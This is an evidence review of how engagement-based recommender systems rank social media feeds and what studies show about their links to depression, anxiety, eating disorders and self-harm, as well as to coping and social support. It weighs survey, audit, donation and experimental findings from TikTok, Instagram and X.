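# Algorithmic curation in social media and users' mental health: symptoms, coping and social support

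## How feeds are curated and what counts as an effect on mental health

In algorithmic curation, software called a recommender system predicts which items a user will respond to and uses those predictions to select or order the items in their social media feed. TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, Facebook and X all work this way by default. Two people who open the same app at the same time see different posts, and what each sees depends largely on what they watched, liked or skipped before. The recommender system also largely determines how many people a post reaches, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out.

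Some studies link these feeds to worse symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Others describe users who found advice, coping strategies or company there that they could not find elsewhere. Researchers interpret this evidence in roughly three ways: curated feeds make symptoms worse, they provide help, or their average effect is small and varies a good deal from person to person. Researchers disagree partly because they use terms loosely. They cite studies of hours spent on Facebook and studies of TikTok's ranking in support of the same claim, and an "effect" may be a questionnaire score, a bad evening or a new friendship.

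### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in detail, so it is the best example to work through. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the 2025 version of that code assembles the "For You" feed each time a user opens it.

The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from strangers, whose posts the software finds using models of the user's interests and past interactions. Filters then drop duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything more than 48 hours old.

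Next, for each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking, replying to or reposting it. The model learns from engagement signals, meaning recorded behaviour such as watch time, likes, comments and shares.

Finally the software turns the 15 probabilities into a single number:

$$\text{score}(u, p) = \sum_{a} w_a \cdot P(a \mid u, p)$$

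Here *u* is the user, *p* is the post, and *a* is each possible action. *P* is the predicted probability that the user will take that action on that post, and *w* is the weight the company gives that action. X (2026) gives the same formula in the notes to a newer release, which ranks posts with a model built on Grok, the company's language model. That code first appeared on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The newer release's list of actions includes viewing a video and "dwell", which means lingering on a post. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, which lower a post's ranking.

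The software then makes a few adjustments to the scores. In the 2025 code, for example, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps only 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, of its score under the default settings. Next, the software sorts the posts, removes some that it has flagged as unsafe, and inserts advertisements.

Some invented numbers show how the sum behaves.

| Action | Weight | Probability for a friend's holiday photo | Probability for a distressing video |
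|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Linger or watch to the end | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Press "not interested" | −20 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| **Score** | | **0.88** | **1.52** |

The video ranks higher, mostly because the user will probably keep watching it, although the photo is ten times as likely to get a like and a tenth as likely to make the user press "not interested". If the company changed the penalty for "not interested" from −20 to −100, the photo would rank higher, with a score of 0.80 to the video's 0.72, even though the user and the posts were the same.

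X's published code shows which actions the ranking system predicts, but not how much weight each one gets. Bekavac and Mayer counted 30 ranking weights in the 2025 code, all with a default of zero; the real values load when the system runs. The only published hint they mention is from 2023, when the analyst S. Messing found a file that gave one reply the weight of 27 likes, or of 150 likes if the person who wrote the post then engaged with it. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* also criticizes X for releasing neither the training data nor the final version of the Grok model.

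Other companies disclose less, but what they disclose looks similar. *Once Generated, Ranked* (2026) describes a newer kind of recommender that generates a whole list of items at once. Its engineers still train it on a weighted sum of views, completions, likes, shares, immediate skips and dislikes.

### Why watch time counts even when the user dislikes the post

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how much engagement they are likely to receive from a given user. It relies heavily on watch time, which is the most plentiful signal on a video app. Most people like or comment on only a small share of what they see, but every post yields a viewing time, even if the user scrolls past it in half a second.

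Watch time is an ambiguous signal. A person may watch a video about self-harm for forty seconds because it comforts them, frightens them, or holds their attention against their will, and the platform records the same forty seconds in each case. Dislike lowers the video's score only if the user acts on it, by skipping quickly or pressing a button such as "not interested", so watching to the end in dismay without pressing such a button does not lower the score.

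Companies have commercial reasons to accept the ambiguity. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that platforms tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these indicate attention they can sell to advertisers. The aim is sometimes explicit. *AgentX* (2026) describes a change to the main feed of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, made primarily to increase watch time, which rose by 0.071 percent. The engineers also checked that the change left their measures of user experience stable.

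Users' engagement can differ from their stated preference (what they say they want when asked). *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm picked for them. This does not mean that people generally dislike what they watch.

The usual alternative to an algorithmically curated feed is a time-ordered one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. It makes no predictions, so lingering on a post doesn't affect what appears later. Users change the feed by following or unfollowing accounts. It is still skewed toward accounts that post often. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, and a time-ordered feed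 is one way to comply.

When a study participant switches from a ranked feed to a time-ordered one, the order of posts changes and most posts by strangers disappear. If the participant feels better a month later, either change could be the reason.

### Symptoms, well-being, coping and support

Symptoms are signs of a mental health condition, and studies of social media nearly always measure them with a questionnaire. On the PHQ-9, which measures depression, people report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, including low mood, poor sleep and trouble concentrating. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27, and clinicians commonly treat 10 or more as a sign of at least moderate depression. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven items and a maximum score of 21, and 10 is again the usual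 cut-off. Both scales have earlier and longer versions, and *When Infodemic Meets Epidemic*, a literature review, mentions the two families of questionnaire as standard tools in surveys of social media use during epidemics. A high score on either scale is a reason to see a clinician but isn't itself a diagnosis.

Well-being is broader and covers how well a person's life is going for them, including mood and life satisfaction. People can have few symptoms and still find life dull, or have a good month despite a long-standing anxiety disorder. The WHO-5 index measures well-being with five positive statements about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 5. Some researchers also count a total below 13 as depression, which makes it harder to distinguish well-being from symptoms.

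Coping is whatever a person does to manage stress or distress, whether or not it helps in the long run. Psychologists often distinguish three kinds.

- Problem-focused coping goes after the source of the trouble. A student who is panicking about exams looks up how to ask for extra time.
- Emotion-focused coping works on the feeling itself, for instance by following a breathing exercise or by finding a less bleak way to see the situation.
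- Avoidant coping turns away from both. The student scrolls until two in the morning so as not to think about the exam.

The last of these can bring relief for an hour, and an endless feed makes it easier than the other kinds. A study that measures only whether social media "helps you cope" will therefore count some behaviour that would worry a therapist.

Social support is comfort, information or company received from other people. Emotional support is sympathy and reassurance. Informational support is advice or knowledge, such as a stranger's account of their first week on an antidepressant. Companionship is the sense of doing things with others. A ranked feed can provide informational support without any exchange between the viewer and the person who posted. It is harder to say whether it also provides emotional support or companionship, and studies that measure only "support" in general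 don't answer that question.

### Two meanings of "bidirectional"

Writers often call the relationship between social media and mental health bidirectional. Some mean that feeds do both harm and good, perhaps to different people or to the same person on different days. *Social media use as a coping mechanism during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites a study of such mixed effects by Beyens and colleagues, in which 46 percent of adolescents felt better after using social media, 10 percent felt worse and 44 percent felt much the same.

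Others mean reciprocal effects, in which a person's symptoms and feed influence each other. For example, a person in a low mood lingers on sad videos, and the recommender system then offers more of them, which lower the person's mood further.

The two claims are independent. Feeds could help some users and hurt others without any feedback loop, and a loop could exist in a population where nobody benefits. The claims also need different evidence. Researchers can show mixed effects only if they look for benefits as well as harms. For reciprocal effects, they have to establish what came first, which a single correlation can't do. *Social Media Activities, Emotion Regulation Strategies, and Their Interactions* cites one study in which support on social media eased depressed feelings, and another in which people with more depressive symptoms had more support there. Both findings can be true, because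 people in distress may seek out support and then benefit from it.

Five types of study supply most of the evidence, and they can show different things.

- A survey questions many people once, and can show that heavy use and symptoms go together but not which led to which.
- A panel study puts the same questions to the same people several times, and can show whether changes in use come before changes in symptoms, although some outside cause, such as trouble at home, may still lie behind both.
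- An audit, in which researchers run accounts with controlled behaviour and record what the platform recommends, can show how a feed responds to that behaviour but not how anyone feels about the result.
- A data donation, in which users hand over their own records from a platform, can show what real people saw and did, and a questionnaire alongside it can link that to how they felt.
- A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to different feeds, or to a break from them, and can show that the difference caused a change, at least in those people over that period.

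Audits based on a platform's output can show how a system behaves, but Bekavac and Mayer also note that they can't show why. Reading the source code might answer that, but hardly anyone has been able to do so. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 auditing studies, only one of which had inspected code directly, and that study did not concern a recommender system.

### The sources of one claim about algorithms

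These distinctions are easy to blur, as a sentence in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* shows. The paper, by Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026), reports on design workshops with social media users who have a mental illness. Its related-work section says that the "effects of algorithms on people were bidirectional". Here "bidirectional" means mixed, because the studies found increased symptoms and also coping and social support. But by the end of the sentence, the symptoms and the support come "from social media use", which is much broader than algorithms. The sentence cites five studies, three of them by other research groups.

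Keles, McCrae and Grealish (2019), in *A systematic review*, searched five databases in May 2018 for research on social media and depression, anxiety or psychological distress in people aged 13 to 18. Thirteen studies qualified, with 21,231 participants, about half of them from one survey in six European countries. The reviewers grouped the studies' measures into time spent, activity (such as posting selfies or checking for messages), investment of effort in the sites, and addiction. Overall, all four were associated with worse mental health, but the individual findings were less consistent. On time spent, three studies found more symptoms among heavier users, two found no link, and an Australian survey of 400 adolescents found less distress among those who spent longer on social media.

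Twelve of the thirteen studies that Keles and colleagues reviewed were one-off surveys. The other followed 874 adolescents over three years and found that growing investment in social media predicted lower mood, a link that disturbed sleep seemed to explain. But the researchers had not measured social media use before they measured mood, and they had no comparison group. Keles and colleagues rated six of the thirteen studies as poor and two as good. They concluded that the link between social media use and distress was a correlation, and that distress might just as well lead adolescents to go online more.

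The review does not cover curation. Facebook was already ranking its feed when these surveys took place, so ranking may have affected the results, but no measure in the review separates its effect from that of hours of use, selfies or messages. The review's literature search also predates TikTok's launch in the United States.

Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Mental health problems and social media exposure during COVID-19 outbreak*, surveyed 4,872 Chinese adults online between 31 January and 2 February 2020, shortly after Wuhan's lockdown began. They asked how often in the past week people had come across news and information about COVID-19 on social media such as Weibo and WeChat. Compared with people who had seldom or never seen it, those who had seen it often had 1.72 times the odds of scoring 10 or more on the GAD-7 anxiety scale and 1.91 times the odds of having both anxiety and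 depression. The link with depression alone was not statistically significant.

Gao and colleagues counted low scores on the WHO-5, a well-being questionnaire, as depression. By that measure 48.3 percent of respondents were depressed, against a national estimate of 6.9 percent for depressive disorders. The outbreak surely accounts for some of the gap, but the choice of measure probably does too, since people could easily score low on cheerfulness in the first weeks of an epidemic without having a depressive disorder. The researchers asked about exposure to frightening news, so someone who read it in a family group chat, with no recommender system involved, would have given the same answer as someone who saw it in a ranked feed. The survey did not measure coping or support.

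For *Is social media bad for mental health and wellbeing?*, O'Reilly, Dogra and Whiteman (2018) held six focus groups in 2016 with 54 pupils aged 11 to 18 in Leicester and London. The pupils thought social media was dangerous. They said it caused depression and even suicide, exposed people to bullying, and was addictive. They were mostly talking about other people, though, and O'Reilly and colleagues suspect they were repeating what they had heard from adults and the press. A few comments were more positive. One pupil described social media as an escape after hours of revision, another as a distraction that made you less stressed, and the groups acknowledged that it could connect people and be a source of support. Of the three studies, only this one offers much evidence on coping and support, and that evidence consists of opinions, some of them about what looks like avoidant coping. None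 of the themes concerned how a feed chooses its posts.

The remaining two studies, earlier work by Milton and other colleagues from 2023 and 2024, do examine curated feeds, through users' own accounts of them. All five studies give some support to the claim that social media use has mixed effects, most of it correlational or anecdotal, but only the two by Milton support the claim about algorithms. Keles and colleagues raise the possibility that distress drives use, but neither their review nor the other two outside studies could test whether a user's symptoms and the feed affect each other.

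## The case that curated feeds worsen symptoms

Researchers who blame algorithmic ranking, rather than social media use in general, for worsening symptoms draw mostly on recent work. Nearly all of it is about TikTok and Instagram, and much of it is about eating disorders and self-harm. The researchers' argument has three premises.

1. A recommender system learns from attention, including attention the user gives unwillingly.
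2. The feed therefore fills with whatever a vulnerable person dwells on.
3. That content makes symptoms worse. People compare themselves with what they see, come to regard dangerous behaviour as normal, copy it, or go over their own distress again and again.

In their review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) come closest to stating the whole argument, writing that TikTok's feed "may interact with vulnerability to reinforce maladaptive comparison and behavioral cycles". Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, give more weight to commercial motives, describing recommender systems as "mechanisms through which commercially driven platforms shape digital mental health". Rachel Hogg, a psychologist at Charles Sturt University in Australia, told the news site PsyPost that on TikTok "the algorithm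 has more influence on what you see online than you do".

The claim that curated feeds worsen symptoms is narrower than the familiar claim that screen time does. If it is right, two people could spend the same hour on the same app and only one of them might end up with worse symptoms.

### Attention the user would rather not give

The first premise is probably true of the software, since platforms count watch time whether or not the viewer enjoys the video. Interviews add some detail about how people end up giving attention they later regret.

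Winstone and colleagues interviewed 27 people aged 14 to 19 in the UK in 2025. Each brought two to ten screenshots from TikTok's "For You" feed or Instagram's "Explore" page, so the conversation could start from real posts. The researchers used grounded theory, building their explanation from the interviews instead of testing an existing one.

One 18-year-old commented on videos to object to them and was shown more of them: "TikTok doesn't know that I'm commenting because I dislike it." Other interviewees also got more of the same content after lingering on it out of curiosity or worry, or after trying to support someone who was struggling. A 19-year-old described opening Instagram for a break when feeling low and hesitating over a couple of videos that matched the mood, "and then it just spirals". Some said that posts about a problem kept appearing after the problem had passed.

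In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) heard much the same from 17 people aged 18 to 25 with experience of disordered eating. The study's themes include "View One, See More", "Morbid Curiosity" and "From Helpful to Unhelpful", the last of which covers cases where people saw recovery videos first and more harmful ones later.

Interviewees can't see the ranking, so they infer it from what turns up, and somebody who expects a spiral will probably notice one. Winstone and colleagues' participants also volunteered, and the researchers kept no systematic record of their mental health. Still, the interviews do establish that people commonly pay attention to posts unwillingly, and the participants' guesses about how the ranking works agree with what companies have published about their signals.

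### What fills the feed

Records of real feeds offer a firmer test. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia, with 49 people who had none. The participants donated their TikTok data, which covered 1.03 million videos delivered by the app over one month. The researchers identified four kinds of video, including "toxic" ones, which resemble the "pro-anorexia" material that encourages people to starve themselves. The table uses the paper's percentages as quoted in Psychology Perspective's *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*.

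| Type of video | Extra in the feeds of people with eating disorders | Multiple of the rate in controls' feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance-oriented | +146% | 2.46 |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.42 |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.35 |
| Toxic eating disorder | +4,343% | 44.4 |

The more a participant's feed leaned towards these videos, the more severe that person's symptoms tended to be.

Michigan State University's *Ask the expert* (2026) misreports the last figure as "over 4,000 times more", which is about ninety times too high. The correct figure is still only a ratio, so the number of toxic videos participants received depends on how rare those videos were to begin with. Participants received about 11,300 videos each, on average. If, hypothetically, one in every 10,000 of the controls' videos was toxic, a typical control would have received about one in the month and a typical participant with an eating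 disorder about 50, still less than half a percent of the feed. If the rate were one in 1,000, the numbers would be 11 and 500. Fifty such videos might matter a great deal to someone in treatment for anorexia, but 500 would be a very different level of exposure.

The participants' own likes explain little of the gap. According to the 2026 review, people with eating disorders were slightly more likely than controls to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to receive them. The review interprets this as a sign that the feed was responding to passive signals such as watch time. That is plausible, but TikTok also uses other deliberate actions, including searches, follows, saves and shares. A participant who never liked a dieting video might still have searched for one.

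The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent on TikTok, although those with eating disorders found it harder to stop. The reviewers conclude that use in general does not drive symptoms, and point instead to the combination of content, curation and existing vulnerability. *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk*, a survey by the American eating disorder charity NEDA, found a similar pattern. People who said social media had triggered eating disorder thoughts or behaviour spent nearly as long online as those who said it had not, but were twice as likely to find body-focused content hard to avoid. The survey was open to anyone interested in the subject, and only 1,164 of the 2,670 people who started it finished, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

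Meta, which owns Instagram, has done comparable research. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (October 2025) described an internal Meta document that the news agency had seen, and a Chinese-language account of the story by 段 gives the figures. Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year about whether they often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then sampled the posts those teenagers saw over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad, "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5 percent of what they saw, compared with 3.3 percent for the others. Posts that Meta classed as adult themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering made up 27 percent of the first group's feeds, nearly double the share for the others.

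Because these are absolute rates, they are easier to interpret than the TikTok percentages. One post in ten is a lot, but the category is broad. It includes posts with "prominent display" of chest, buttocks or thighs as well as posts about disordered eating, and none of them broke Instagram's rules. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and pointed to its plan to align what teenagers see with the standard for PG-13 films.

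Self-harm content reaches many people besides those with a diagnosis. Bear, Soneson and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content*, used a 2025 survey of 32,102 pupils aged 11 to 18 in England, mostly in Liverpool and Oxfordshire. Of the 28,797 who answered the relevant question, 34.5 percent had come across self-harm content online in the past month, more than half of them only once or twice. Those pupils were then asked how they had come across it and could tick several answers. 66.2 percent said it had appeared in their feed or as a suggestion while they were browsing, and 7.5 percent said they had searched for it. So a little over a fifth of the pupils who answered the first question had seen self-harm content through a feed or suggestion within a month.

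Pupils who had seen this content only without searching for it had worse mental health than pupils who had seen none. Each standard deviation increase in depression score was associated with 1.53 times the odds of being in this group, and 2.30 times the odds of being in the group who had seen it only by searching. About 70 percent of pupils who searched for the content had seen it more than once or twice, compared with 41 percent of those who had never looked for it. Bear and colleagues suggest that deliberate searching may shape later recommendations and so lead to further encounters, but people who search for something may also simply find more of it.

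Two features of the survey make it weaker evidence about ranking. The "unsought" group includes pupils who clicked a misleading link or found the material embedded in something unrelated, so the odds ratios don't isolate exposure through feeds. The survey also let pupils decide what counted as "content about self-harm", so a graphic image would count the same as someone's story of recovery.

Campaigners have stated the second premise more boldly. Revealing Reality (2025), a research firm, surveyed 1,897 teenagers in 20 UK schools and found that 37 percent had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the past week. The Molly Rose Foundation, the charity that commissioned the survey, put the figure at 68 percent for teenagers with low well-being and said this suggested that algorithms were "targeting those at greatest risk of its effects". A survey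 of what teenagers remember seeing can't establish that, because unhappy teenagers may follow different accounts or be more likely to remember a bleak post. TikTok also objected, according to The Independent, that the study "generalises health and wellness content as inherently risky".

### From what people see to how they feel

The third premise needs a different kind of evidence, since a feed could fill with dieting videos without worsening anyone's symptoms. Supporters of this premise cite four mechanisms, and the evidence for them is uneven.

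Social comparison is the explanation with the most research behind it. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people judge themselves by comparison with others, and a feed full of bodies that seem better than their own gives them a discouraging standard. In the 2024 study by Griffiths and colleagues, people with eating disorders compared their appearance with what they saw on TikTok much more often than controls did. The difference was 0.86 standard deviations, so the average person with an eating disorder made such comparisons more often than about four in five controls.

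Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024), in *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, proposed that engagement leads to recommendations, then to comparison, and then to eating disorder symptoms. According to PsyPost, 230 people from the University of Western Australia, mostly women, filled in questionnaires and reported their own TikTok use. The expected links appeared. But this was a one-off survey, and students with more symptoms may have sought out more of this content.

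Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in *#ForYou?*, tested cause and effect more directly with a randomised experiment. They analysed results from 273 women aged 18 to 28, most of them in Australia. One group watched seven to eight minutes of TikTok videos in which young women restricted their food, joked about starving themselves and gave weight-loss tips. About a minute was "fitspiration", meaning workouts and diet drinks that promised a smaller waist. The other group watched clips of nature, cooking, animals and comedy. Before and after watching, both groups answered the same questions about how satisfied they felt with their bodies at that moment and how far they had adopted society's standards of beauty.

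| Measure | Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body satisfaction (1 to 9) | Pro-anorexia videos | 4.10 | 3.66 | −0.44 |
| | Neutral videos | 4.39 | 4.22 | −0.17 |
| Acceptance of beauty standards (22 to 110) | Pro-anorexia videos | 68.91 | 70.79 | +1.88 |
| | Neutral videos | 67.18 | 66.80 | −0.38 |

Women who watched the neutral videos also became less satisfied with their bodies, which Blackburn and Hogg had not expected. They suggest that answering the same questions about one's appearance twice in a short time may be enough to make anyone more critical, or that the clips themselves may have had an effect, since about two minutes of them showed arms, legs and hands. They also suggest that social media in general may lower body satisfaction a little. A third group that answered the questions twice without watching anything would have helped to separate these explanations,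 but the experiment had none.

Subtracting the control group's fall from the main result leaves a drop of 0.27 points that the pro-anorexia videos can account for, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. The shift in beauty standards, calculated the same way, is about as large. Both effects are small but statistically reliable. Hogg told PsyPost that she was surprised to find any effect after such a short "dosage", given that the average user spends about an hour and a half a day on TikTok.

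The experiment may understate the effect on more sensitive people. Of the 838 women who agreed to take part, 555 did not complete the survey, and most of those left during questionnaires on body image and eating, before the videos. Blackburn and Hogg suspect that the questions upset them. The study also excluded women with a diagnosed eating disorder, although the argument is mainly about them.

The videos, however, focused far more on disordered eating than any feed described so far. Roughly six minutes in seven dealt with it, whereas a much looser category of content made up 10.5 percent of what the worst-affected teenagers in Meta's research saw. The researchers chose the videos, so the experiment tested content but not ranking. It also didn't test whether the videos affected symptoms, because the women filled in the eating disorder questionnaire only once, before they watched anything.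 Heavy TikTok users scored somewhat higher on average than light users, but the difference was not significant.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Griffiths and colleagues' review lists Pryde and Prichard's experiment on fitspiration videos among those in which exposure lowered young women's body satisfaction or self-esteem. But Blackburn and Hogg report that, in the same experiment, the videos worsened mood and prompted more comparison without changing body dissatisfaction. They suggest that videos of people exercising may draw attention to what a body can do, and note that Pryde and Prichard's selection left out the harsher themes common in fitspiration.

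The second mechanism is normalisation. Much of the material, such as "what I eat in a day" videos, calorie counting, cleanses and before-and-after pictures, would not seem dangerous to most viewers, and the people who post it often present it as wellness. Blackburn and Hogg think it matters that the people on TikTok are usually ordinary and about the viewer's age, because pressure to be thin may have more effect when it comes from peers than from models. They also suspect that watching many short videos in a row gives viewers the sense that everyone eats this way. Acceptance of beauty standards rose in their experiment, which fits this idea, but a change measured minutes after one compilation is weak evidence of what months of such videos would do.

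The evidence that people imitate self-harm they see online is mostly self-reported. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports a survey of more than 5,000 people, nearly all with a history of self-harm. Of those with such a history, 77 percent said they had harmed themselves more severely as a result of seeing self-harm content online, and 76 percent said they had done the same thing they saw, or something very similar. These figures come from an unusual group. *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* covers a broader sample of 3,549 young people and adults in early 2024. Just over half had seen such content. Most of them said it worsened their mood, and a minority said they had harmed themselves as a result. The odds of such self-harm were about four times as high among young people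 as among adults. Both surveys rely on respondents to judge what caused their own behaviour, which is hard to know.

Rumination, going over one's distress repeatedly without resolving it, is the mechanism most closely tied to ranking, because a feed that keeps returning to one subject makes it hard to think about anything else. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes research with adults who have eating disorders, one of whom said of weight-loss stories that "you move on to the next video and it's the same again". The researchers found that such repetition could intensify guilt and obsession with food. The 19-year-old who told Winstone and colleagues about a spiral described something similar. Neither group of researchers measured rumination before and after people used a feed, so the evidence for this mechanism is so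 far limited to users' own accounts.

### People who already differed

Apart from the experiments, nearly all of this evidence compares people who were different to begin with. Someone with anorexia is likely to search for diets, follow people who post about them and linger on pictures of thin bodies. Her feed would then differ from a healthy person's even if it had no effect on her. Meta's researchers described their own findings as a correlation and said that some teenagers may have gone looking for the posts. Bear and colleagues say that their survey can't show whether exposure led to distress, distress to exposure, or both.

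One answer from people who hold this view is that a feed can do harm without having caused the illness. Griffiths and colleagues' review is largely about people who are already ill, and advises clinicians to check whether a patient's "For You" page is interfering with treatment. By this reasoning, the difference between the two groups' feeds is itself the problem, because the people shown the most dieting videos have the most reason to avoid them. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that the videos make ill people worse, which Blackburn and Hogg's experiment could not test because it excluded them.

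Another answer is that users' own choices do not fully explain what they see. The gap in exposure was much larger than the gap in active engagement, and most of the English pupils who met self-harm content had not looked for it. Audits can provide further evidence, because no user's illness can explain what the feed shows. NEDA recounts a 2022 test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened TikTok accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Accounts with usernames about weight loss received up to 12 times as many self-harm videos as standard ones, which supports the second premise but not the third.

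Bear and colleagues support the third premise with research on traditional media, where there is better evidence that portrayals of self-harm and suicide can influence vulnerable people. They see "little reason to assume" that online content has less influence. The comparison seems fair for graphic images and descriptions of methods, but it is weaker for the broad category in their survey, which would also include advice on how to stop self-harming.

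Griffiths and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether sustained TikTok use in itself worsens eating disorder symptoms over time, and the few studies that have followed users for weeks or months have not settled the question. Legal action has gone ahead despite this uncertainty. In August 2026, Kerr reported in *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction* that lawyers for 29 US states had accused Meta of concealing internal research showing Instagram was addictive for teenagers. In October, the company settled with a teenager partway through a trial over claims that social media had caused depression and eating disorders, so her case against Meta ended without a verdict on what had caused her illness (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

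## The case that curated feeds provide coping and support

People who suspect they have a mental illness often have reasons not to ask about it. Their family may treat the subject as shameful, local therapists may have long waiting lists, and they may not know what to search for online. Researchers who see value in curated feeds think ranking can help these people in particular. Based on a few seconds of watching, a recommender system can show them a stranger who describes the same trouble, so they get information, a sense of being understood and perhaps some company without having to ask anyone. The same mechanism fills some people's feeds with dieting videos, but some of the content that holds people's attention is good for them.

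The most detailed evidence comes from two interview studies led by Ashlee Milton at the University of Minnesota. Participants in both studies also reported a good deal of harm, and some of them were the same people who described the benefits.

### Information that arrives without a search

For *Seeking in Cycles* (2024), Milton, Maestre and colleagues interviewed 17 people aged 18 to 33 between October 2022 and February 2023. All had been diagnosed with a mental illness, or had diagnosed themselves, within the past year. The researchers asked where participants had looked for information and support, then sorted the answers into themes.

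Participants went back and forth between search engines and social media. Google gave them lists of symptoms, which some found hard to connect with their own lives, while videos showed what living with a symptom was like. One participant learned the term "time blindness", a poor sense of passing time, from TikTok and could then look it up. Another would see a video about a condition, read the symptoms on Google, and rewatch the video to check whether the symptoms matched.

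Some participants came across mental health information without looking for it. "Information found me", said one, who saw a TikTok video listing common diagnoses among young people, including attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The participant saved it, and similar videos spread through the feed. Another had been using a TikTok creator's housework tips before suspecting that they might have the condition behind the tips. A third, seeking therapy for the first time, said that therapists' videos had made therapy seem normal and shown that you don't need to be in crisis to go.

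Stigma kept many participants from posting. One feared for their career and had thought of opening a second account because friends could see who they followed. A ranked feed suits someone in that position because they can watch videos without having to follow, join or post anything.

The earlier study, *I See Me Here* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2023), looked only at TikTok. The researchers interviewed 16 users aged 17 to 53 who had engaged with mental health videos. Fourteen of them posted their own videos once a week or less. Before the interview, each participant sent in videos that had given them a sense of self or community, and one that had seemed unexpected. During the interview, they drew a picture of TikTok as they experienced it.

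The researchers distinguished three kinds of helpful video. Informational videos covered symptoms, diagnosis and therapy. Pragmatic videos dealt with daily life, such as how to clean the chewable jewellery that helps some people with sensory processing, or a reminder to drink water. Comfort videos were unrelated to mental illness and mostly showed kittens, though in one a man played a father telling his child that a broken mug can be replaced. One participant used informational videos to work through trauma and feel less alone, and watched kitten videos to cheer up.

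Participants disagreed about whether this was a community. Some felt they belonged to one, while others saw only a collection of topics or thought community members should at least comment. Milton and colleagues call these groupings "permeable" because their boundaries are loose and outsiders can easily look in. All 16 participants still felt they had received support without posting or asking for it. Research on social support usually assumes that one person asks for support and another responds, knowing who asked. On TikTok, viewers can feel comforted by a creator who isn't addressing anyone in particular. This is some evidence that a feed can provide emotional support, but it remains unclear whether it can provide companionship.

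Participants also described harms in the same conversations. When the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, one participant looked for other trauma survivors on TikTok and found them helpful. But TikTok then kept showing trauma videos, many unrelated to this person's own experience, and they prolonged the low moods. The researchers compare the feed to a runaway train. Several participants felt they could not get such material out of their feeds, and some stopped using the app to get away from it.

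In the 2024 study, the participant who had found the housework tips useful was also one of the harshest critics. This participant felt "almost encouraged to get worse" by seeing people who were more severely ill, and compared waiting for the next relevant video to playing a "dopamine slot machine". The account suggests that a feed can help and harm the same person at much the same time. In their 2026 paper, Milton and colleagues quoted this participant's "dopamine slot machine" phrase as if several participants had used it.

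### What ranking adds to an online community

Much of this help doesn't depend on a personalised feed. One participant in *Seeking in Cycles* went to the ADHD forum on Reddit, sorted the posts by votes, and read other people's stories and the recommended resources. Sorting by votes gives everyone the same list. Another participant preferred private Facebook groups. People who only read a forum also get information and reassurance without revealing anything, so silent support did not begin with personalised feeds.

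The main advantage of a ranked feed over an ADHD forum is that it can reach people before they know the term, suspect that it might apply to them, or decide to visit a forum. Most participants in the 2024 study stopped searching once they had an answer to their original question and let their feeds bring them more. This is convenient for people who want to keep learning, but a feed is harder to leave than a forum.

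The feed was less good at delivering practical advice about therapy. Participants wanted to know how to find a therapist, what therapy would cost and how to tell whether a therapist was a good match, but one of them never saw videos about choosing a therapist. Such advice varies from place to place and probably holds attention less well than a personal story, so engagement-based ranking may be poor at showing it to the people who want it.

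### How many people use feeds this way

*Harnessing the feed* (Chaudhary, 2024) reports a survey for ReachOut, an Australian online mental health service for young people. Of the 2,078 Australians aged 16 to 25 who responded, 73 percent had used social platforms as a mental health resource. Some 27 percent had since stopped, while 46 percent still did so, and 21 percent did so at least once a week.

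Access to care seems to affect who turns to social platforms for mental health information. Among young people, 48 percent of those in remote areas looked for it there every week, compared with 20 percent in major cities. Of the respondents who had a diagnosis or whose answers to a distress questionnaire suggested a serious condition, 51 percent said they used social platforms because they lacked access to professional help, but 54 percent said they preferred looking online to getting professional help.

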